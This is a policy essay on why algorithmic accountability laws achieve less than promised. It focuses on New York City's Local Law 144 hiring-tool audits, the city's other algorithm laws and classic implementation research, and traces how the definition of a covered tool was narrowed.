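# Why algorithmic accountability laws deliver less in practice than they promise

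## What algorithm accountability laws require, and the New York City record

Algorithmic accountability laws require governments or companies to disclose, test or justify the software they use to make decisions about people. Such software is called an automated decision system (ADS), even if it only helps a person decide. New York City's child welfare agency, for example, uses a model that ranks open investigations by the risk of severe harm to a child. The agency's quality reviewers can look at about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year, and they use the ranking to choose which ones. The model appears in the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), a yearly list required by city law.

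An accountability mandate is a legal duty to disclose, assess, audit or justify the use of an automated system. The oversight body is the office, agency or task force that has to make the mandate work. The implementation gap is the difference between what legislators wanted from a mandate and what happens once agencies and companies carry it out. For many mandates, this gap has been large. Political scientists have studied such gaps in other fields of law since the 1970s.

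### One rejected applicant

A woman who lives in Queens might apply for a job at a Manhattan office and be rejected by e-mail without any recruiter opening her file, because the employer's screening software scored her résumé below the cut-off.

New York City's Local Law 144 covers this situation. It forbids employers to use an automated employment decision tool (AEDT), the law's term for this kind of hiring and promotion software, unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also tell applicants about the tool. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, a research institute's comment on the draft rules, called the law one of the first in the world to require an independent bias audit of any algorithmic system. But many things have to go right for the law to help the woman in Queens.

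1. The software has to count as AEDT. New York City Council's *NYC Local Law 144* (2021) reaches tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The enforcing agency pinned that phrase down in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The employer must rely on the tool's output alone, weight it above every other criterion, or let it overrule other conclusions. If a recruiter gave the score the same weight as years of experience, the law does not apply and her case ends here.

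2. The employer has to recognise that the law applies and obtain a bias audit, a yearly calculation by an independent auditor of how the tool's results differ by sex and race. The main figure is the impact ratio: one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. In the department's worked example of a résumé screener, 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants get through, so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. The auditor may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and the published ratio may therefore describe mostly other companies' applicants.

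3. The employer has to post a summary of the audit on its website before using the tool.

4. The employer has to give notice at least ten business days before use. A line in the job posting or on the careers page is enough, whether or not she reads it. The employer owes this notice only to city residents, so a commuter from New Jersey who applies for the same job need not get one.

5. She has to do something with the notice. The statute has it "allow a candidate to request an alternative selection process or accommodation", but under the department's rule the employer need not provide an alternative process. She can also write to ask what type of data the tool collects, where the data come from and how long the employer keeps them. The law gives her no right to see her score or to learn why she failed.

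6. If the employer skipped a duty, someone has to find out. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the agency's web page on the law, has a link for complaints about a missing audit, summary or notice. The trouble is that the notice is how she would have learned about the software, so an employer that leaves it out also removes her reason to complain. State auditors found that the department had received two complaints in the period they reviewed, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026).

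7. The employer or the software's vendor has to fix the tool or stop using it. Nothing in Local Law 144 compels either of them to, because the law sets no ratio that a tool must reach.

In the department's other worked example, an imaginary employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. The share is 75% for the highest-scoring groups and 25% for Asian women, which gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. The example shows how to do the calculation, but the rule attaches no consequence to the result. An employer that posted those figures and gave notice could keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. It might well be breaking another law, however, and Local Law 144 leaves intact an applicant's right to sue and the powers of the city's human rights commission.

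Even when all seven steps work, none of them reopens the woman's application. At best, she learns that software was involved and how it treats people like her on average, and later applicants are screened with a better tool.

### Paperwork, changed conduct and better outcomes

People who disagree about whether a law like this works are often judging it by different results. A mandate can produce paperwork, such as an audit summary on a website or an agency's yearly list. It can change conduct, as when a vendor retrains a model or an employer stops using one. It can also improve outcomes, which in hiring means less discrimination against applicants.

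Posted audits are easier to verify than changes in conduct, and better outcomes are the hardest to verify. Anyone with a browser can check whether an audit has been posted. To establish that conduct changed, an investigator needs to know what the employer or vendor was doing before the law, and neither has much reason to disclose it. To establish that outcomes improved, an investigator needs hiring rates by group over several years and a way to estimate what those rates would have been without the law.

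Complying with an audit law does not guarantee that an employer changes its conduct, or that a change helps applicants. An employer could post a faultless audit and change nothing. It could also drop a biased tool and return the screening to equally biased recruiters, which would leave applicants no better off. The law could also have an effect that the audits don't show. A vendor worried about an embarrassing ratio might fix its product before the first audit, and the public file would then show good numbers but not the improvement.

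The size of the implementation gap therefore depends on what lawmakers wanted to achieve, and accounts of Local Law 144 differ on this. Data & Society described it as a law about openness that makes employers account for how their systems treat job seekers. *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), a report by the New York City Public Advocate, the city's elected watchdog, described it as an effort "to combat discrimination in hiring". Full compliance with the law's posting duties would close the gap if the goal was openness, but might not narrow it at all if the goal was to combat discrimination.

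Official progress reports tend to cover only paperwork. In 2023 Mayor Eric Adams's administration published an AI Action Plan with 37 goals, and a spokesperson later said the city had "addressed" 35 of them. Route Fifty's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* observed that it was unclear which goals the city had started and which it had completed. The city's yearly list of agency tools grew from 31 tools for 2022 to 86 for 2025. That is more disclosure, but the count cannot show whether any agency uses its tools more carefully.

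### The New York City measures

Five measures make up the core of the city's record.

- 2018: Local Law 49 set up a task force to study the automated decision systems that city agencies use and to recommend how to govern them. By Route Fifty's account, nearly twelve months went by before the task force met in public, and its report came out only after a year and a half.
- 2020: The Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act requires the police department to publish a policy for each surveillance technology it uses, covering the technology's use and impact. Three more laws on police surveillance followed in 2025, one of them on facial recognition, as intro.nyc's *Local Laws of 2025* records.
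- November 2021: The City Council passed Local Law 144 on hiring tools. The start of enforcement slipped from 1 January to 15 April 2023, as the law firm behind Crowell & Moring's *NYC Updates Proposed Rules & Announces Public Hearing* noted, and then to 5 July 2023.
- 2022: Local Law 35 requires every city agency to report each year on the algorithmic tools it uses in decisions that affect the public. (The city's technology office labels it a law of 2021.)
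- November 2025: The GUARD Act, short for Guaranteeing Unbiased AI Regulation and Disclosure, creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess agencies' tools before use, take complaints from the public and carry out corrective action. The office must also set minimum standards for agencies and publish a list of the AI systems it has assessed.

Local Law 49 sought advice. The POST Act and Local Law 35 require the government to disclose information about itself, while Local Law 144 requires private employers to pay for an audit. The GUARD Act adds a permanent office with powers over other agencies.

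The city's later measures also look like attempts to repair earlier ones. On the task force's suggestion, Mayor Bill de Blasio created the post of algorithms management and policy officer. The city cut that post in 2022 under Adams and moved its duties into a new technology office. The Adams plan followed in 2023, and the Council's technology chair, Jennifer Gutiérrez, argued for the GUARD Act by citing that plan's weakness. New York City Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office* (2025) criticizes "guidance without standards" and principles that agencies were free to ignore. This is a sponsor's promotional press release, but the Council seems to have shared its view, since New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), the page for the bill that creates the office, records a vote of 48 to 0.

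The New York City Council continues to legislate on algorithms. Its *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees. In May 2026 Council Member Julie Won introduced a bill to create another oversight body, inside the department that enforces Local Law 144. In October the Council held what EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, called a rare council-wide hearing on further AI bills.

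### Why New York, and what one city cannot show

Few governments have tried as many kinds of mandate as New York City, whose laws cover police technology, child welfare models and private hiring software. The City Council writes these laws, but the agencies that must carry them out have answered to three mayors: de Blasio, Adams and, since January 2026, Zohran Mamdani. Adams had just over a month left in office when the Council passed the GUARD Act, so nearly all the work of building the new office, due by June 2026, fell to Mamdani. City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026), published that July, found money for six employees in the budget but no sign that the office existed.

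Outsiders have also examined the city unusually closely. The state comptroller, who does not answer to the mayor, has audited both the city's use of AI and its enforcement of the hiring law. The enforcement audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The comptroller's office also followed up on the AI audit, and McDonough (2026), in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, reported that the city had only partially implemented the 2023 recommendations. Such follow-up is valuable because it is easy to promise improvements when an audit comes out. Academic researchers and journalists can examine the city's record too. Local Law 144 puts audit summaries on public web pages, and Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026) lists New York among the few cities that publish exactly which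 algorithms their agencies use.

This record cannot establish how Local Law 144 affected hiring discrimination, because there is no otherwise identical New York without the law to compare it with. Hiring software and the job market both changed a great deal after 2023, so a rise or fall in discrimination over those years would not by itself show the law's effect.

The five measures are also not independent trials. They came from the same Council, several depend on the same technology office, and the later ones were written to address failures of the earlier ones. If most of them disappoint, the cause could be something about accountability mandates in general or something about New York, such as how its mayors and Council share power. Distinguishing between these explanations requires evidence from other governments.

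New York City's record is a limited guide to how these laws would work in smaller or larger jurisdictions. A small town has no technology office to compile a list like the one New York draws from 58 agencies, and it may have no local press or advocacy groups to read it. A national regulator can reach companies and impose penalties that a city cannot. Under Local Law 144, the fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, although each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Weak results under these fines are poor evidence of what larger ones would do.

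The evidence probably overstates the laws' failures, too. A missing audit or an unstaffed office is easy to see and attracts news coverage, but a vendor that fixed its model in the spring of 2023, before enforcement began, would have had no duty to tell anyone.

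## What implementation research says about why laws lose force

Before the 1970s, most scholars of government treated carrying out a law as routine work and assumed that the interesting politics ended when the law passed. Najam (1995), in *Learning from the Literature on Policy Implementation*, traces this attitude to an older idea of government as a machine, in which a few people at the top set policy and subordinates dutifully carry it out. The attitude became hard to defend after researchers examined what had become of the Great Society, President Lyndon Johnson's expansion of federal social programmes in the 1960s. One of them, Richard Elmore, summed up the pattern as "grand pretensions, faulty execution, puny results".

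The researchers disagreed about why laws lose force, which matters for accountability mandates because the right remedy depends on the cause. If few employers post a bias audit, the drafters may have written a poor definition, the enforcing agency may lack staff, employers may be evading the law, or legislators may never have expected much from it. A council that hires inspectors will waste money if the law's definition leaves out most employers.

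### Oakland and the arithmetic of clearances

Pressman and Wildavsky studied a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California, in *Implementation* (1984, first published 1973). The Economic Development Administration, a US government agency, wanted to create permanent jobs for minority workers. It planned to pay for an aircraft hangar and a terminal, and a private company would lease the terminal, expand and hire. In O'Toole's (2011) account, *The EDA in Oakland*, the money was available, local people seemed well disposed and there was little conflict. But after several years, almost nothing had happened.

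Pressman and Wildavsky attribute the failure to causes "of a prosaic and everyday character". Many participants had to give their approval and then keep to their agreements. A clearance is one participant's approval, without which the project cannot go on. If each clearance has the same probability *p* of being granted, independently of the others, the probability that all *n* are granted is *pⁿ*.

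A programme that nearly everyone supports can still be more likely to fail than to succeed if it needs many approvals. The Oakland programme needed 70 clearances. If each had a 95% chance of being granted, the chance of getting all of them would be about 3%, and at 99% each it would be about 49%. At 95% each, the chance of complete success falls below half by the fourteenth clearance.

The same calculation applies to the rejected applicant in Queens, whose case had to pass seven steps for Local Law 144 to work as intended. If each step had a 90% chance of going right, all seven would go right 48% of the time. If each had an 80% chance, all seven would go right 21% of the time. A legislator who inspected any single step might find little wrong with it.

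But this result depends heavily on assuming that each consent is independent, and Elinor Bowen challenged that assumption in 1982. People who run a programme can ask again after a refusal. If the second request also has a 95% chance of success, the chance of eventual consent rises to 99.75%, and the chance of collecting all 70 consents rises to about 84%. Those running the programme can also bundle approvals. Ten packages at 95% each give a 60% chance of success, compared with 3% for 70 separate requests. These numbers only illustrate Bowen's tactics. She also suggested using early consents to make later ones more likely, and scaling a policy down.

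Alexander (1989) was harsher in *Improbable Implementation*, finding no empirical basis for the probabilities and concluding that the model fits only one special case of how governments carry out policy. O'Toole adds that the book started with a gripping story and fitted the theory to it afterwards. So the 3% is best read as a warning about policies that need many successive agreements, not as an estimate of any real programme's chances.

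The steps in accountability mandates are not independent either, mainly because one party often controls several of them. Under Local Law 144, the employer obtains the audit, posts the summary and gives the notice. If 80% of employers performed each duty and the duties were independent, only 51% would perform all three. If instead the same employers performed every duty and the rest performed none, 80% would perform all three. That would be better for applicants overall, but the remaining 20% would leave no documents for an outsider to find.

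Better evidence for the basic idea comes from California, where state commissions regulated building along the coast. Sabatier (1986), in *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Approaches to Implementation Research*, reports that the commissions were more successful at protecting scenic views than at opening beaches to the public. They had all the legal authority they needed to protect views, but they needed the cooperation of at least half a dozen other agencies to provide beach access. This comparison holds the agency and its staff roughly constant, which the Oakland case could not do.

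If clearances are the reason an accountability mandate weakens, an investigator should find more delays than refusals, supportive officials on all sides, and faster progress wherever someone merges two approvals into one. New York City did postpone the start of enforcement under Local Law 144 twice. But opponents can also benefit from delay, so the investigator would have to know who asked for the postponements.

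A law can also get every clearance and still fail. Sabatier credits the Oakland book with a second insight, that every policy contains a theory about how to bring about the change it seeks. In Oakland, the theory was that a company with a new terminal would hire the people the agency wanted hired. Sabatier's own example is air pollution, where US authorities had more success reducing what cars emit than reducing how far people drive, because they understood and controlled more of the factors involved.

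The theory behind Local Law 144 seems to be that publishing a bad impact ratio will embarrass the employer or alert applicants and their lawyers, and that employers will then demand fairer tools. If that theory is wrong, audits will appear on time but hiring will not change, and more inspectors would not help.

### Vague goals and open conflict

In 1995 the political scientist Richard Matland proposed that different laws fail in different ways, depending on how ambiguous the policy is and how much the parties fight over it. He used ambiguity and conflict to define four types of implementation, each with its own deciding factor.

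| | Little conflict | Much conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals and means | Administrative: money and staff decide the result | Political: power decides the result |
| Vague goals or means | Experimental: local conditions and whoever takes part decide the result | Symbolic: the strongest local coalition decides the result |

In this table, "symbolic" describes what happens to a vague and contested law. It does not imply that the legislators were insincere. *Policies that Succeed and Programs that Fail* (Zahariadis and Exadaktylos, 2016) uses the two high-conflict types to study Greek higher education, where governments have passed laws over bitter opposition.

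New York City's 2018 task force law probably began as the experimental type. It left open what counted as an automated decision system and what a good recommendation would look like, and few people had reason to oppose a request for advice. Conflict grew when members wanted details of actual systems, which agencies had little to gain by supplying. This pushed the law towards the symbolic type. On Matland's account, the outcome then depended on which side was better organised inside city government. The agencies had the advantage because the task force had no power to compel anyone.

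In Matland's terms, Local Law 144 looks symbolic at passage and political afterwards. In 2021 its supporters could read it as a law about openness or as a law against discrimination, and nobody knew how much help from software amounted to "substantially" assisting a decision. Employers, vendors and advocates argued over the draft rules at more than one public hearing. The final rule of 2023 removed much of the vagueness, with a formula for the impact ratio and a test for when an employer relies on a tool, but the conflict remained. Under Matland's model, the result would then depend on whether the enforcing department had the power and the will to make reluctant employers comply.

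The department achieved some of that clarity by narrowing the law to employers who let a tool's output dominate the decision. Advice to "write clearer laws" doesn't account for this loss of coverage. Clear goals may also matter less than early researchers believed. Sabatier, who had once listed "clear and consistent" objectives as a condition of success, later called the emphasis a mistake, because very few programmes meet the condition even after ten years. Norway's regional colleges had to serve local students and local research while also meeting national academic standards. They excelled at few of these tasks but did acceptably on all of them, and Sabatier proposed judging programmes by whether they perform acceptably across their goals. An evaluation of Local Law 144 could likewise set one minimum for openness and another for reduced discrimination.

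A researcher who already knows how a law turned out can choose the category in Matland's model that fits the outcome, and the placements above may have this bias. A fairer test would have people score a law's ambiguity and conflict from its text and hearing record before enforcement starts, then compare the scores with what happens later.

### Discretion at the front line

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), Michael Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public on a government's behalf have too many cases and too little time, so they invent routines and shortcuts to cope. The public experiences these routines as the policy, whatever the statute says. Supervisors cannot eliminate these workers' discretion, because nobody can write a rule for every case or watch every decision.

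Accountability mandates also depend on decisions by front-line workers. An analyst decides whether a spreadsheet that scores cases belongs on the agency's yearly list of algorithmic tools. A clerk decides whether a badly worded complaint is about hiring software. A recruiter decides how much weight to give a score, which sometimes determines whether Local Law 144 applies.

If Lipsky is right, compliance should vary a great deal between offices that work under the same law. Two agencies with similar software would file very different lists, depending on the workload and habits of the people who fill in the form. Sabatier describes a Swedish study of job training by Benny Hjern and colleagues that found something similar. Success depended far more on the skills of particular local people than on the efforts of central officials.

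Recent research on AI record-keeping reaches a similar conclusion from a different tradition. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) builds on Philip Agre's work from the 1990s on how organisations rearrange jobs so that computers can track them. In Agre's account, an organisation breaks an activity into units, sets rules for combining them, gets people to work accordingly, installs the means to record the activity, and inspects the records. People begin to work with the recording in mind. Chappidi and colleagues argue that record-keeping duties for algorithms set off the same process. In one of their examples, an employer uses software to monitor office attendance through badge taps. Once the employer has to document how the software works, employees can learn what it measures and change their behaviour accordingly.

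They also surveyed 100 practitioners and found that record-keeping was widespread, that what organisations wanted from their records clashed with what outsiders required, and that some employees resisted the new practices. A survey of this size can show that such resistance exists, but not how common it is under any particular law. The findings suggest that a duty to keep records can change the work being recorded, so an inspector who reads the records later may not be seeing ordinary practice.

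Legislators have more influence over how a law is carried out than Lipsky's account can suggest. Sabatier objects that researchers who start with front-line officials take those officials' attitudes as given. Most officials of the California coastal commissions favoured environmental protection because the drafters of the law had divided the power of appointment between state and local governments to produce that result. A researcher interviewing the officials might have put their attitudes down to luck. The drafters of the 1970 Clean Air Act also worked to give environmental groups the right to go to court. Drafters of an accountability mandate can similarly choose who exercises discretion and who may challenge it, though they can't remove it.

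### Organisations that define their own compliance

Employers may also help decide what a law means. The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed this idea from the US Civil Rights Act, which banned employment discrimination without clearly defining it. According to *Organizations and Law*, a summary of Edelman's 1992 article by the podcast Talking About Organizations, employers had to work out for themselves what the term covered and how to measure their own compliance. They had an incentive to choose visible measures that disrupted their business as little as possible, such as a written policy or a dedicated office.

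*Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) examined how courts treated these measures. Managers' ideas of compliance spread from one employer to the next, and judges came to accept them too. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because the organisations that a law regulates help to determine its meaning. The result is symbolic compliance, in which an employer adopts the formal measures a law requires but leaves the practice it was aimed at unchanged. This can happen without cynicism, since a personnel manager may sincerely believe that fairness consists of posting an audit.

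In a review of the book, the law professor Kimberly Krawiec identified three conditions that encourage symbolic compliance: an ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and intermediaries who interpret the law for others. Local Law 144 meets the first condition because its definition of covered tools is ambiguous. It partly meets the second because the impact ratio is a clear measure but has no pass mark. It meets the third because auditors, vendors and law firms interpret the law for others.

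Edelman's theory predicts that employers will at first comply in different ways and then converge on a standard package that consultants sell. Officials will begin to treat the package as proof of compliance, while selection rates by race and sex barely change. If researchers found that employers who adopted the package became measurably fairer than similar employers who did not, that would count against the theory, at least for this law.

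The accounting scholar Michael Power (1999) made a related criticism of auditing in *The Audit Society*, arguing that the public expects more from audits than they can deliver, and that audits often have harmful side effects on the organisations that undergo them. Much of the growth in auditing came from checking systems of control, according to *Séminaire "Philosophie et Management"*, notes on Power's work from the French research centre LIRSA. An auditor of this kind checks that a company has a procedure for testing its software, but may never test the software. Chappidi and colleagues distinguish records of what should happen in a system from records of what does happen, and a company can pass an audit based on the first kind regardless of what its system does.

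Where Power's criticism applies, organisations would have thick files and favourable reports but unchanged conduct, and each scandal would bring demands for even more auditing. New York's bias audit is a partial exception because it examines a tool's scores and selections, which are closer to conduct than written procedures are. But the audit covers only the tool, and a recruiter could still treat applicants with equal scores differently.

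Power (2021) later softened the argument in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, still holding that audit trails tend to reproduce and expand themselves, but adding that auditing does not inherently destroy value and may create it. Researchers could test whether a particular audit law creates or destroys value by comparing what organisations did before and after they began keeping the audit trail.

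### The case for waiting

These theories encourage pessimism, but Sabatier thought much of it came from studying laws too briefly. Most studies followed a law for four to six years. His best example of what they missed is Title I of the Elementary and Secondary Education Act of 1965, a federal programme of compensatory education. An early study concluded that it was changing very little, and blamed ambiguous objectives, dubious theories, resistant officials and supporters who could not organise locally. A critic could say almost the same of Local Law 144.

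Later studies of Title I covered ten to fifteen years and found that school officials' behaviour and pupils' achievement had both improved a fair amount. The programme's supporters had learned from the early failures. They clarified the objectives, drew on better research about what works, and built constituencies in the states and localities. The early study's conclusion about the programme may therefore have been wrong, even if its findings about the schools it examined were accurate.

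Sabatier had wider evidence too, though he was assessing his own framework and warned readers to be sceptical of that. With Daniel Mazmanian he had listed six conditions for effective implementation:

- clear and consistent objectives;
- an adequate theory of how the policy will work;
- a legal structure that encourages compliance;
- committed and skilful officials;
- lasting support from interest groups and political leaders;
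- no social or economic change that badly undermines that support or the theory.

Legislators can address the first three factors in the statute, but the others depend mostly on what happens later. Researchers had applied the list to 24 cases, only seven of which Sabatier and Mazmanian had chosen themselves. Support from the agency carrying out the law was the most consistently important factor, and in six of the cases the founders had secured it by creating a new institution. New York's GUARD Act also provides for a new office, but that office can't support the law until it has staff.

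On Sabatier's timescale, Local Law 144 should not be judged until at least 2033, ten years after enforcement began. There are good reasons to judge it sooner. Opponents learn as well as supporters, as Sabatier conceded, and in ten years a vendor can learn to describe its product so that it falls outside the law's definition. Schools also changed slowly enough that a programme from 1965 still made sense in 1979, but hiring software changes faster. And defenders of any law, however bad, can use the advice to wait to put off judgement indefinitely.

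It is more useful to look early for the process that rescued Title I. After three or four years, an investigator can check whether officials have settled what the law is for, whether anyone has produced better evidence about what works, and whether an organised group now depends on the law and defends it. The last may be the hardest to achieve for an audit law, because most job applicants have no idea that an audit exists, whereas parents and teachers could see a school programme.

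A related defence is that a weak first law is a step towards a stronger one. Supporters pass what they can, then use its failures to argue for the next bill. New York's record fits this account reasonably well, since the city began with a task force that had no powers and the Council later voted unanimously to create a permanent office. But public concern about AI rose sharply over the same years, so the Council might have created the office even without the earlier law.

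There is also some evidence that a first step can be too small. Sabatier reports research on European universities which found that modest and sweeping reforms both did badly. Sweden's 25/5 scheme, which waived the normal entrance requirements for adults over 25 with five years' work experience, attracted too little commitment to achieve much. Germany's attempt to remake its whole higher education system provoked too much resistance. Britain's Open University did best, because it was ambitious enough to attract devoted supporters but left existing universities mostly alone. A task force that can only make recommendations looks more like the Swedish scheme.

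A weak law might even delay a strong one, if legislators can point to it whenever someone demands action. Later debates should show whether the weak law helped bring about a stronger one or took its place. Sponsors of a new bill might cite what the first law uncovered, or opponents might cite the first law as a reason to do nothing. Sponsors have more to cite if the first law produces data and employs permanent staff.

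### Telling the explanations apart

Najam found that scholars who disagreed about theory kept naming the same influences on implementation, which he grouped into five: the content of the policy, its institutional context, the commitment of those who carry it out, their capacity, and the clients and coalitions whose interests it affects. Content corresponds roughly to bad drafting. Commitment and coalitions correspond to resistance, which can come from officials as well as from the companies a law regulates. The explanation that a law was deliberately symbolic fits these categories badly, because it concerns what the legislators wanted.

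These explanations are easy to confuse. Opponents who lose the vote on a bill can still shape its definitions or its budget, and their resistance will then look like bad drafting or lack of capacity. A tiny budget may mean that legislators wanted a law for show, or that the city was short of money that year. The most convincing evidence comes from cases where one factor changes and the rest stay the same, and from records of who asked for a particular wording or budget cut.

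| Explanation | What one would expect to see | Evidence that would tell it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Bad drafting | Willing employers and agencies ask whether the law covers them and reach different answers | Compliance improves after a clearer definition, with the same staff and penalties |
| Lack of capacity | Officials want to act but leave complaints unopened and reports unread | Compliance improves when the office gets staff and expertise, with the same legal text |
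| Resistance | Companies or agencies withhold information, or rearrange tools and records to escape the law | Clearer text and more staff bring new forms of evasion, and compliance improves only when evasion becomes costly |
| Deliberate symbolism | Legislators publicise the law but leave out money, deadlines or penalties, and never ask for results | Records show that sponsors knew of the flaws and turned down cheap repairs, before and after the failure became public |

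## Defining which systems the law covers

The duties in an accountability law apply only to the systems its definition covers. An employer that decides its software falls outside the definition does not have to tell anyone how it decided. Drafters can define the covered systems by how they work, what they do, or how much a human still decides, or they can list them, and Local Law 144 does all four.

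### What each kind of definition catches

A definition by technique covers software built in a certain way, such as with machine learning, in which a computer calculates from past data how much weight to give each piece of information. An engineer can usually tell whether a product qualifies without asking how anyone uses it. But software can discriminate whatever its technique. An employer could write a formula by hand that deducts points for every year out of work, which would tend to push mothers down the list. A definition limited to machine learning would not cover that formula, because a person set the penalty. Brown (2023), writing for the audit firm BABL AI in *Public Comments on the Proposed Rules for Local Law 144 of 2021*, warned the city that its technical wording would exempt many simple algorithms of this sort.

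A definition by function covers software that affects a certain kind of decision, however the software works. *Int. 1894-2020* (Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, 2020), a letter to the City Council from twelve civil rights, labour and technology groups, proposed covering anything that "aims to automate, aid, or replace human decision-making relevant to employment". This wording would cover the handwritten formula, online personality tests and databases that recruiters use to store and sort applications. Read literally, it might also include a spell-checker that a recruiter runs on a cover letter.

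Some drafters base coverage on how far the software displaces human judgement, on the view that a tool that decides alone is more dangerous than one that advises. But this depends on how an office uses the software as well as on the software itself. *Auditing Work* (2024), a study based on interviews with 16 people who worked with Local Law 144, points out that two employers could use the same model from the same vendor and disagree about whether the law covers it.

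A list is the easiest definition to apply and probably the quickest to go out of date. Local Law 144 lists junk email filters, calculators and spreadsheets among its exclusions, but it excludes only tools that do not "automate, support, substantially assist or replace" decisions and do not materially affect people. A spreadsheet that ranks applicants might therefore still fall under the law. The status of a tool that merely "supports" a decision is unclear, because the sentence on covered tools omits that verb while the sentence on excluded tools includes it.

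### From the 2020 bill to the 2023 rule

The hiring law began in February 2020 as a bill that defined the systems it covered mainly by their technique. According to Crowell & Moring's *NYC Considers Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Hiring* (2020), it applied to a system "governed by statistical theory", including linear regression, neural networks and decision trees, that "automatically filters candidates" in a way that establishes a preferred candidate. The bill put the audit duty on companies that sold such tools in the city, so each seller would have classified its own product once for all its customers.

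The twelve groups called this definition "underinclusive" and declined to support the bill. The Council then rewrote it. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021) records that the new text passed on 10 November 2021 and that the mayor returned it unsigned. The statute's test is whether a tool's output "substantially" assists or replaces an employer's judgement. This test is broader than the original bill's in that the software does not have to filter anyone.

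But the Council also moved the audit duty from the seller to the employer. *Auditing Work* attributes this mainly to the limits of the city's jurisdiction, since few developers are based in the city. Whether the law covered a product now depended on how each customer used it, and the statute did not define "substantially".

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection supplied a definition in September 2022 and revised it that December. National Law Review's *NYC Issues Proposed Rules for Its Automated Employment Decision Tools Law* quotes the first draft, and Workforce Bulletin's *New Proposed Rules for NYC’s Automated Employment Decision Tools Law* describes the change.

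| Text | What the software must do, or how the employer must use it |
|---|---|
| Bill, February 2020 | It "automatically filters candidates" and so establishes a preferred one |
| Statute, November 2021 | The employer uses it "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" |
| First draft rule, September 2022 | The employer relies "solely" on the output, or gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to "overrule or modify" other conclusions |
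| Second draft, December 2022, and final rule, April 2023 | The same three tests, with "or modify" deleted |

Most of the narrowing came with the first draft. In ordinary English, a tool can help substantially with a decision without being the main influence on it, but the rule covers a tool that helps only if it outweighs or overrides everything else. Data & Society objected that this covers only tools that replace human judgement entirely or predominantly, whereas most hiring software sorts and scores applicants for a person who then decides.

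The rule also defines a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position. It therefore does not cover software that chooses who sees a job advertisement or which strangers a recruiter should approach, and the people this software passes over may never learn that there was a job.

The department did widen one part of the definition. The drafts covered software only if its settings were refined through cross-validation (checking a model against data held back from its training) or by using training and testing data. Mondaq's *NYC Issues Final Regulations on Automated Employment Decision Tools Law* explains that the final rule dropped this condition. The rule now requires only that a computer at least partly identify the inputs and how much each one matters. That seems to include ordinary statistical regression as well as newer methods, but it still leaves out formulas written by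 hand.

### Who asked for the changes

Software companies and employers wanted a narrower definition. *Comments on the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2022), from the software trade group BSA, asked the department to delete "or modify" from the definition. BSA argued that "substantially" sets a relatively high threshold, which a tool does not meet by merely contributing to a decision. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022) went further, asking the department to delete the whole third test and exempt software that searches résumés for skills or experience.

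The department deleted "or modify" two months later, saying only that it wanted "greater focus". It did not grant the Chamber's exemption, and its final rule gives sorting résumés by keyword as an example of a covered kind of output. In January 2023 the software vendor Workday praised the revised definition in its *Public Comments on Proposed Rule Amendments* (2023) and asked the department to keep it. SHRM (2023), which represents human resources professionals, still thought the definition was too broad.

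Auditors and civil society groups wanted a wider definition, which would also have brought auditors more business. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Revised Proposed Rules to Implement Local Law 144 of 2021* (2023) called the deletion "a loophole that could swallow the law", because an employer could call the software's output a recommendation and its staff could then approve every recommendation without thinking. The group proposed covering any tool whose output is "an important or significant factor" in the decision. *Testimony of Daniel Schwarz* (2023), given for the New York Civil Liberties Union, pointed out that an employer could give two tools equal weight and the law would cover neither.

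*Auditing Work* counted 46 comments from that January, including 13 from civil society organisations, seven from software developers, six from employment law firms and four from audit firms. Labour unions were not well represented. The paper concludes that industry lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. Some of its authors had commented on the rule, so they were not neutral.

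The public record supports part of that conclusion. Industry groups asked for two words to be deleted, and they were. But the three tests were already in the September draft, so comments on that draft cannot explain them. Several interviewees who knew how the law was written pointed to earlier lobbying by vendors and large employers. The published comments neither confirm this nor rule it out.

### A résumé ranker under three texts

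Suppose a company in Manhattan receives 200 applications for an accounting job. Software trained on the company's past hires ranks the applicants. A recruiter sees each person's rank beside their résumé and bookkeeping test result, then picks 20 people to interview.

Under the 2020 bill, the seller would probably have needed an audit, because the software learned its weights from data and a ranking establishes preferred candidates. The seller might have argued that the tool sorts people rather than filters them, but how the recruiter read the ranking would not have affected whether the bill applied.

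Under the statute alone, coverage depends on whether the rank "substantially" assists the recruiter. It very likely does, since the company presumably bought the software so that its recruiters wouldn't have to read all 200 files with equal care. Brown also argued that employers in general buy hiring tools because they expect substantial help. A court could disagree, but a cautious employer would get an audit.

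Under the final rule, the employer can answer no to all three tests. The recruiter does not rely solely on the rank, because the résumé and bookkeeping test result are on the same screen. Nobody has assigned weights, and the recruiter can sincerely say that the rank and the test result count equally. The rank doesn't overrule an earlier conclusion, because the recruiter sees everything at once. The September draft might have covered a recruiter who had marked an applicant as doubtful and then moved her up to "possible" after noticing a high rank, but that is harder to argue now that the words "or modify" are gone.

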